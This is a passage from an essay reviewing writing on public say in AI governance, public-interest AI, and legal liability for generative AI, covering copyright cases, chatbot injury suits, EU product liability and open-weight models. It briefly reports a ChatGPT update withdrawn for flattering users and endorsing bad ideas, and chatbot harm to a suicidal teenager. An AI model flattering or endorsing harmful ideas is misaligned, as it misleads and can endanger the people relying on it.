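The agreement is weaker still on what oversight would involve. Bengio and LeCun might both say yes to "oversight" but disagree about which companies to oversee and whether anyone could block a release. Bengio's worry about systems whose effects nobody can foresee supports requiring a regulator to approve each powerful model before its release. LeCun's view, as Didier tells it, supports rules for the platforms that spread content, or perhaps labels on AI-made images. LeCun's employer was also giving away the weights of its Llama models, which a strict licensing system could have stopped.

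In *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), John P. Nelson writes that people can agree about AI ethics only "on the tamest of terms". His example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about making extinction risk a global priority, which prominent figures signed.

Nelson would start from "public values", the goals that nearly everyone in a society already endorses. In a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by his coauthor Barry Bozeman, over 90 percent supported freedom of speech and physical safety, and over 80 percent supported privacy. Starting from these values may not resolve much, since "privacy" is about as vague as "fairness". Nelson admits that people disagree about what the values mean in practice, and he proposes letting them debate it in public forums and letting states experiment. This has worked on narrow questions. In 2025, for example, Congress passed the TAKE IT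 DOWN Act against non-consensual explicit images, real or AI-made. It has gone less smoothly on broader questions. Colorado, one of his examples of state leadership, has ended up in court against the Justice Department.

### Speed and representation

Public deliberation is slow. Nobody could recruit, brief and hear from a citizens' assembly within the 30 days that the June 2026 executive order allows for government access. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* notes that urgency can become a reason to leave people out. A recent statement on AI's economic effects called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act at once, and mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

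Many decisions about AI don't have a 30-day deadline. A school can consult parents before it buys monitoring software, and a research funder can take a year to set its priorities. Values also change more slowly than models, so a public that has decided how much surveillance it will accept needn't decide again with every release. Public participation seems workable for these choices. It seems close to useless during an emergency review of a model that can break into operating systems, though the public could help decide beforehand what reviewers should look for.

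AI might speed up public engagement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes language models as an emerging tool for this purpose, and a model can summarize ten thousand comments faster than a clerk can. But whoever runs the model then has some influence over what the public appears to think. Andrejevic's warning about software standing in for citizens also applies here.

Another question is who counts as "the public." *Considering "Community"* (2024), a Forum reply by an assistant professor at the University of Virginia, points out that the word "community" is vague and that anyone using it should say who they mean and who is convening them. The letter focuses on students, who have to use automated proctoring and plagiarism detectors without any say. It proposes student technology councils that would take part in a university's purchasing decisions.

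Civic groups could speak for people who have no council, but they are short of money. Nathalie Guay, who runs an inequality research center in Montreal, wrote in *Inviting Civil Society Into the AI Conversation* (2024) that research projects often ask such groups for unpaid contributions before letting them join. In a survey she cites, 61 percent of responding charities said they didn't understand how their sector could use AI.

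Choosing citizens at random avoids the problem of self-appointed spokespeople. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* sharply criticizes these "mini-publics", small groups of citizens who study an issue and make recommendations. It accuses their supporters of wanting democracy without politics, as though calm discussion could remove differences of power. This criticism seems right about any assembly whose advice a company can ignore, but it is weaker against one whose recommendations a legislature has promised to vote on. Lerman (2026), in *Toward a Framework & Evidence for Innovation in Co-Governance*, welcomes experiments in shared decision-making but says they need careful design and systematic research, so it is too early to be confident about which formats work.

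### Proposals for public-interest AI

"Public-interest AI" is a loose term for systems that people build and govern to meet public needs, including those that aren't profitable to meet. Most of the essays' practical proposals fit this description, but different people would have to carry them out.

Gentelet's proposals depend mainly on legislators. She wants Canada to give an official such as the privacy commissioner a stronger mandate to review public-sector AI, with dataset audits and mandatory impact assessments. Parliament would have to grant the powers and pay for the auditors, and a review limited to government systems would not cover a private company's chatbot. She also wants ordinary people to be able to challenge algorithmic harms in court, which would require new legal rights and affordable lawyers. A policy counsel at the Center for Law and Social Policy replied by citing Baltimore,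 where community leaders sued and ended an aerial police program that had recorded the movements of nearly 90 percent of residents, but won no reparations.

In *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All* (2024), Shobita Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman of the University of Michigan want the public involved much earlier, when someone decides what to build. They describe Pittsburgh residents who suffered from a factory's pollution but lacked the data to interest officials. Computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon came to their meetings and built a system that combined air readings, wind data, video of the smokestacks and residents' reports of smells. Federal environmental regulators then agreed to check whether the factory was following the rules, and less than a year later its owner said it would shut the plant. Parthasarathy and Katzman contrast this with One Laptop per Child, which sent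 poor children computers that broke often and needed electricity their homes didn't reliably have.

The closure may have had other causes, but the residents clearly got a tool they could use. It is less clear how the method would work for a large language model, which serves millions of people who want incompatible things from it. Parthasarathy and Katzman concede that working with communities may be slower and harder to scale.

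One set of proposals would have funders pay for community-led projects and universities teach the social effects of technology in core engineering courses, with accreditation bodies enforcing the requirement. Legislators would protect whistleblowers and require an equity assessment before an AI product goes on sale, modeled on environmental reviews for construction. People from marginalized groups would be paid to take part in these assessments. The most demanding proposal is to prohibit technologies that disproportionately harm such groups. New York set a small precedent when it banned facial recognition in schools, after a study by the state's technology office found that even accurate systems would violate civil rights.

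Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, focuses more on the institutions around the technology. *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation* (2024) begins with the Belmont Report of 1979, whose principles guide the boards that review research on human subjects in the United States. Many AI ethics frameworks copy the report. London thinks its approach protects participants reasonably well but looks at only one study at a time. Every cancer trial in a country could pass review even if the trials together favored the health needs of wealthy patients. Review boards also don't oversee the politicians, philanthropists and executives who decide what to fund.

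London defines a just society as one where everyone has real freedom to form, pursue and revise their own plan of life. Under London's approach, governments and funders would look for places where institutions such as hospitals or courts fail to secure that freedom, then use money and regulation to close the gaps. For instance, they might reward a company for building medical AI for patients the market neglects. When AI destroys jobs, government and civil society would share with the inventor the duty to help workers find new ones.

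London's test gives participation a standard it lacks for judging what a community asks for. A neighborhood might want cameras that track outsiders, for example, and the test gives a reason to refuse them. But he says little about who applies the test. A panel of philosophers could run his system without consulting anybody, which is roughly what the other essays complain about.

The most concrete evidence comes from workplaces. *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development* (Ballantyne, Forlizzi and Weise, 2024) describes research on hotels where an app told housekeepers which room to clean next. The app ranked rooms by guest priority and ignored the distance between them, so housekeepers pushed 200-pound carts back and forth across huge buildings, a problem they could spot immediately. Another project asked bus drivers about automation and concluded that self-driving technology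 can't replace everything drivers do, such as helping passengers in medical emergencies. That is plausible, but two transport unions were partners in the research and had an interest in the answer. The hotel finding is easier to trust because anyone can check it against a floor plan.

Ballantyne, Forlizzi and Weise argue that federal agencies should require grant recipients to work with unions and should pay for building those relationships. They also want companies to report more about their workforces, and Congress to strengthen collective bargaining. The National Science Foundation signed an agreement with the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, in September 2024. In the Forum exchange *Workers and Technology* (2025), Shalin Jyotishi of the think tank New America supported the plan but warned that researchers lack the skills, incentives and resources to carry it out. Jyotishi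 suggested starting with pilot projects.

Unions also give only some workers a say. The AFL-CIO's unions represent about 12.5 million people, fewer than one in ten American workers, and TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025) blames labor law and corporate resources for keeping many others out. Grant conditions also have limited reach. The federal government spent about $1.75 billion on nondefense AI research in 2022, but private companies fund the leading models and don't need the grants.

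One response is for the public to own some of the technology. Harvard's Ash Center uses the term "public AI" for publicly owned computing, data and models, combined with utility-style regulation of private AI companies. This would cost governments a lot and directly challenge corporate power, which official discussions have tended to avoid. The February 2025 AI summit in Paris made public-interest AI one of its themes, but Birhane criticized the summit in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* for overlooking how AI concentrates markets and corporate power.

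Some communities already have leverage over big technology companies because of data centers. The journal's Summer 2026 issue, *Rules for Robots*, includes an essay on how communities are learning to bargain over them. A company can ignore a town's opinion of its chatbot, but it needs land, electricity and often a local permit to run one.

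## Who answers for harm from generative AI

Gentelet's proposal to let people challenge algorithmic harms in court would help only if they knew whom to sue. With generative AI this is often unclear, because one organization may collect the data, another may train the model and a customer may write the prompt. Copyright owners have filed many lawsuits, so copyright law offers good examples of how judges and scholars assign responsibility.

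Crawford and Schultz (2024), in *Generative AI is a Crisis for Copyright Law*, argue that the technology breaks assumptions copyright has relied on for centuries. In a typical lawsuit, a court compares one work with one unauthorized copy, but no court can do this for every work in the largest training datasets. LAION-5B, which developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contains 5 billion captioned images, and a later dataset, CommonPool, contains 12.8 billion.

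The outputs are also a problem because they have no legal author. Copyright gives authors a temporary monopoly as an incentive to create, and algorithms don't need incentives. The US Copyright Office therefore refuses to register machine-made work, much as a macaque could not own the selfies it took with a photographer's camera. The person who wrote the prompt probably doesn't own the result either, since the model determines more of it than they do. Crawford and Schultz conclude that billions of works have no owner and that anyone can use them for any purpose.

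The claim about authorship was mostly right. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in March 2025 that an author must be human. But "for any purpose" is too strong, because the Copyright Office accepts that someone who edits or arranges AI output can own the copyright in their contribution, and an output without an author can still copy someone else's work.

### Who copied Mickey Mouse?

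Crawford and Schultz ask who initiates the copying when a generator produces Mickey Mouse. It could be the researchers who gathered the data, the company that trained the model or the user who prompted it. For example, a parent making a birthday card might ask an image generator for "a cartoon mouse in a wizard's hat" and get Mickey as the sorcerer's apprentice from *Fantasia* (1940). That version is still under copyright, although the earliest Mickey entered the US public domain in January 2024.

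LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, gathered its data long before anyone wanted a card. It published links and captions rather than pictures, although it downloaded pictures to check that the captions matched. Disney could sue over the downloads, but that claim wouldn't depend on whether the generator ever drew a mouse. In September 2024, a Hamburg court rejected a photographer's suit against LAION, relying on an exception for scientific research.

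The company that trained the model copied pictures to train it, and often runs the generator too. It can filter the training data, block some prompts and check the output. But it didn't choose this picture and may have tried to prevent it. Courts also disagree about whether a model is itself a copy. London's High Court held in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion was not a copy, because it doesn't store the images. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained memorized song lyrics, and held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when the models reproduced them.

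The user, who wrote the prompt and sent the card, may be liable for copyright infringement. Someone who types "Mickey Mouse" seems much like a person using a photocopier. The parent only described a mouse in a hat but could still be liable, because US law doesn't require intent for direct infringement. Not knowing that the image infringed can reduce the damages, but it doesn't remove the liability.

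More than three parties may be responsible. *Talkin Bout AI Generation*, a 2025 law article, divides the production of AI content into eight stages, including further training of an existing model and putting it into a product. Crawford and Schultz make the question harder than it is by asking who initiated "the copying", as if there were only one copy. Whoever gathered the data may be responsible for downloading it, and whoever trained the model may be responsible for the copies used in training. Somebody else may be responsible for the card, which is the only hard case.

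### Making the AI system the infringer

*Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Goodyear 2024) proposes the AI system itself as a fourth candidate. Michael Goodyear, then at New York University's law school, starts from "volition", the test courts use to decide who caused a machine to copy something. When viewers recorded television on a remote device, courts decided that the viewer, rather than the company running the device, had made the copy. Goodyear thinks that with generative AI usually neither the user nor the developer causes the infringement, since neither can predict the output. He therefore argues that courts should treat the system as a fictitious legal person, as they treat a corporation, and call it the direct infringer.

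A generative AI system has no money, so the practical question is when people are liable for what it does. Under Goodyear's "notice-and-revision" test, a developer that learns of a specific problem has to take steps to stop similar infringements. A developer could be liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Developers or users who encouraged the system to infringe could also be liable.

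In the birthday card case, the parent would owe nothing, and the company would owe nothing for the first picture. Once Disney complained, the company would have to stop its generator from producing similar pictures of Mickey or risk paying. A user who deliberately worked around a filter to get such a picture could be liable too.

In US law, nobody can be liable for contributing to an infringement unless somebody infringed directly. If neither the parent nor the company did, Disney's complaint would have no legal force. Goodyear's artificial person serves as the direct infringer, though the fiction looks odd.

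In one of two replies printed in the journal's Winter 2025 Forum under the title *AI and Copyright Law*, a clinical associate professor of management and analytics at NYU argues for leaving responsibility with users, who can run plagiarism software before they publish anything. The professor points out that nobody has held a photocopier liable for its misuse. But chatbot users, unlike people using a photocopier, can't see the original. They can easily spot a copy of Mickey Mouse, whom everybody recognizes, but would struggle to spot a copy of an obscure illustrator's work, even though the illustrator probably needs the protection more.

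A law professor at the University of Texas calls Goodyear's artificial person a "conceptual scarecrow" and wants an open debate about what developers owe. Making developers liable for every infringing output would lead them to block too much, because they get only part of the benefit of legitimate uses but would pay for all the infringement. Requiring them only to answer complaints would be too lenient, since they make the design choices that create the risk. The professor proposes a negligence standard, under which a developer that took reasonable precautions would not be liable.

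| Proposal | The parent asks for "a cartoon mouse" | The parent asks for Mickey by name |
|---|---|---|
| Goodyear | Nobody pays at first; the company may pay if it ignores a complaint | The parent may pay for encouraging the infringement |
| NYU letter | The parent is responsible | The parent is responsible |
| Texas letter | The company pays if it skipped reasonable precautions | The company pays if it skipped reasonable precautions |

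Negligence seems the best of these approaches. It would let Disney ask whether the AI company had filtered out famous characters before release rather than waited for the first complaint. Judges would have to decide what counts as reasonable while the technology changes, but they do that in other industries.

Goodyear's rule has also become harder to apply. Goodyear cited online providers' duty to remove infringements they know about as a model for AI developers. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has since limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. If courts extend that limit to AI companies, a copyright owner could win a case against an AI system, which has no money to pay damages, and recover nothing from anyone else.

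That argument is already under way in the real case closest to the birthday card. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, and Warner Bros. sued a few months later. In Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the Supreme Court's decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Midjourney wants to know how the studios use AI because it hopes to show that they also train on other people's unlicensed work (Sizov 2026, *Midjourney*). The case was still at the evidence stage in late September, when a magistrate judge approved a procedure for handing over Midjourney's training data, according to PayAuthors (2026).

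### Was training fair use?

Crawford and Schultz predicted that US courts would probably accept AI training as fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of a work without its owner's permission. They relied on the 2015 Google Books case, in which Google had scanned books to build a searchable index. Their prediction has held up reasonably well in trial courts but badly in the first appeal.

Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on training in June 2025, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on their facts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its models hurt the market for their books, but suggested that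 authors with better evidence could often win. In May, the Copyright Office had similarly said that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, says the court approved the deal in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. Calling it that is misleading, because the judge had already ruled for Anthropic on training and the remaining claim was about the pirated library. Andrews draws the same distinction in *Why friction around AI copyright liability is likely to continue*.

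Anthropic's settlement covered roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. US law normally allows damages of at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement, so a trial could have cost the company from $375 million to $75 billion. Crawford and Schultz were right that scale matters, but it has affected the amount of money at stake more than the legal analysis.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used summaries of court opinions from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing legal search engine. It was the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). In its opinion, quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on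 someone else's editorial* (2026), the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and Ross's use "minimally transformative at best".

Ross was an easier copyright case than most. Jahner (2026) notes in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's system did not generate content, the summaries involved little creativity, and the two products competed directly. The court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though lawyers expected to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

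Mills reads the decision much more broadly, as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. If other courts adopted that view, AI companies would lose many cases, partly because their own licensing deals help create such a market. Both California judges had rejected lost license fees as a reason to deny fair use. On 5 November, Williams (2026) still described the question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

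### An experiment on the public

Copyright owners have a statute that sets damages for each work, but people whom AI harms in other ways have had less to rely on. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (2024), Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University argues that companies releasing generative AI are running an experiment on society without the safeguards that medicine adopted after its own scandals. These include the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report, which followed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for four decades.

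Taylor traces the change to software in "continual beta", which companies release unfinished and adjust as they watch people use it. Earlier examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. Generative AI extends the experiment to people who never signed up, such as a client whose lawyer files a brief citing invented cases. European officials plan to test AI in regulatory sandboxes, but Taylor doubts that sandboxes are meaningful once the technology is inside ordinary applications. Taylor also objects that much regulation leaves safety to individuals, who are the subjects of the experiment.

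Existing research ethics committees don't fill this gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that many AI projects are exempt from review because they don't directly intervene in a person's body or life. Research on publicly available datasets is often exempt too.

Mary L. Gray's *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* (2024) is about how researchers should conduct their work. Gray begins with a 2014 study in which Facebook and Cornell University manipulated the feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without asking them, to see whether emotions spread online. Gray argues that removing names from data isn't enough protection. In 2006 AOL published 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified a woman in Georgia within days.

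Gray would keep the Belmont Report's principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice but extend them to groups, because a model can harm people who never contributed data to it. Researchers would get informed consent, consult the communities they model and share the benefits. Gray's example is ASL Citizen, a collection of about 84,000 videos of American Sign Language. Signers agreed to take part and could withdraw their videos, and researchers who use sign language helped run the project.

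This is a good model for a dataset that people make on purpose, but it is much harder to apply to a language model that learns from billions of web pages, whose writers nobody could realistically contact. Withdrawal is difficult too, since deleting a page from the dataset doesn't remove its effect on a finished model. Gray's framework also depends largely on researchers choosing to follow it, and a company rushing to release a product may not.

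One objection to Taylor is that all software gets tested in use. Testing before release can't cover everything millions of people will do with a mapping app or a spreadsheet, and few people want an ethics board to approve each update. Real use also reveals problems quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas.

The reply is that the stakes differ. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, want the definition of safety to depend on a technology's actual effects instead of its maker's description of it. They discuss an engineering definition that calls a system "safety-critical" if its failure could endanger life or cause serious economic or environmental damage. A chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager advice plainly meets this definition, while a spreadsheet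 rarely does. The ChatGPT update supports Taylor, because OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good and the public found the problem. Taylor's label fits products that people rely on in a crisis, but it is too broad if it also covers trivial failures such as an awkward poem.

### Injury suits and European liability rules

Families have since sued over that kind of harm. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and let most of the case proceed. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also kept Google in the case, partly on the theory that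 it had supplied a component.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided who was responsible. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed a similar suit against OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and said Adam had violated its terms of use. This defense resembles the NYU professor's view that users should answer for what they do with a tool, and it is least convincing when the user is a child and also the victim.

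The Florida ruling partly meets Taylor's request because it shifts attention from the individual's choices to how the company designed its product. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, unlike a medical ethics board's review, which happens before anyone takes part in a trial.

The European Union has gone further by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product, including medically recognized psychological injuries, even if it wasn't careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and the rules cover only products that go on sale after that date.

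The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, such as when a hiring system wrongly rejects someone. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### When anyone can run the model

None of the sixteen essays in the two 2024 collections focuses on open-weight models, though Gray praises ASL Citizen for releasing its data and code under open licenses. Open-weight models make responsibility harder to assign. Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight image generator, trains it further on stills from *Fantasia* and uploads the new version to a website. The parent then runs it on a laptop to make the birthday card. Disney might now also sue the hobbyist or the website, and the original developer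 may not know that either exists.

Goodyear's rule works badly here. Disney can ask the website to remove the file, but the original developer can't revise copies that people have already downloaded. A negligence rule still applies to choices the developer made before release, such as which training data to use. The rule can't do much about the hobbyist's later training, which may undo the developer's precautions.

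There are good reasons to accept some of this risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models spread power beyond a few companies and let outsiders study how the systems work. A hospital can also run one without sending patient records to another firm. The researchers proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department similarly advised against restricting open weights at the time but recommended monitoring the risks.

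Marginal risk is a sensible test, but its result changes as models improve. An open image generator adds little danger when people already have Photoshop, but an open model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos would add a great deal. The case for holding the original developer responsible is therefore strongest for dangers the developer could have found by testing before release.

Europe's new directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, it is liable for the software's defects. A business that substantially modifies a product can also take on the manufacturer's liability. This protects volunteers and usually leaves an injured customer with a business to sue. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a large company that gives its model away to attract customers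 for something else. If a hobbyist modifies a free model and it injures someone, the victim may have to prove that the hobbyist was negligent, and the hobbyist may have no money to pay damages.
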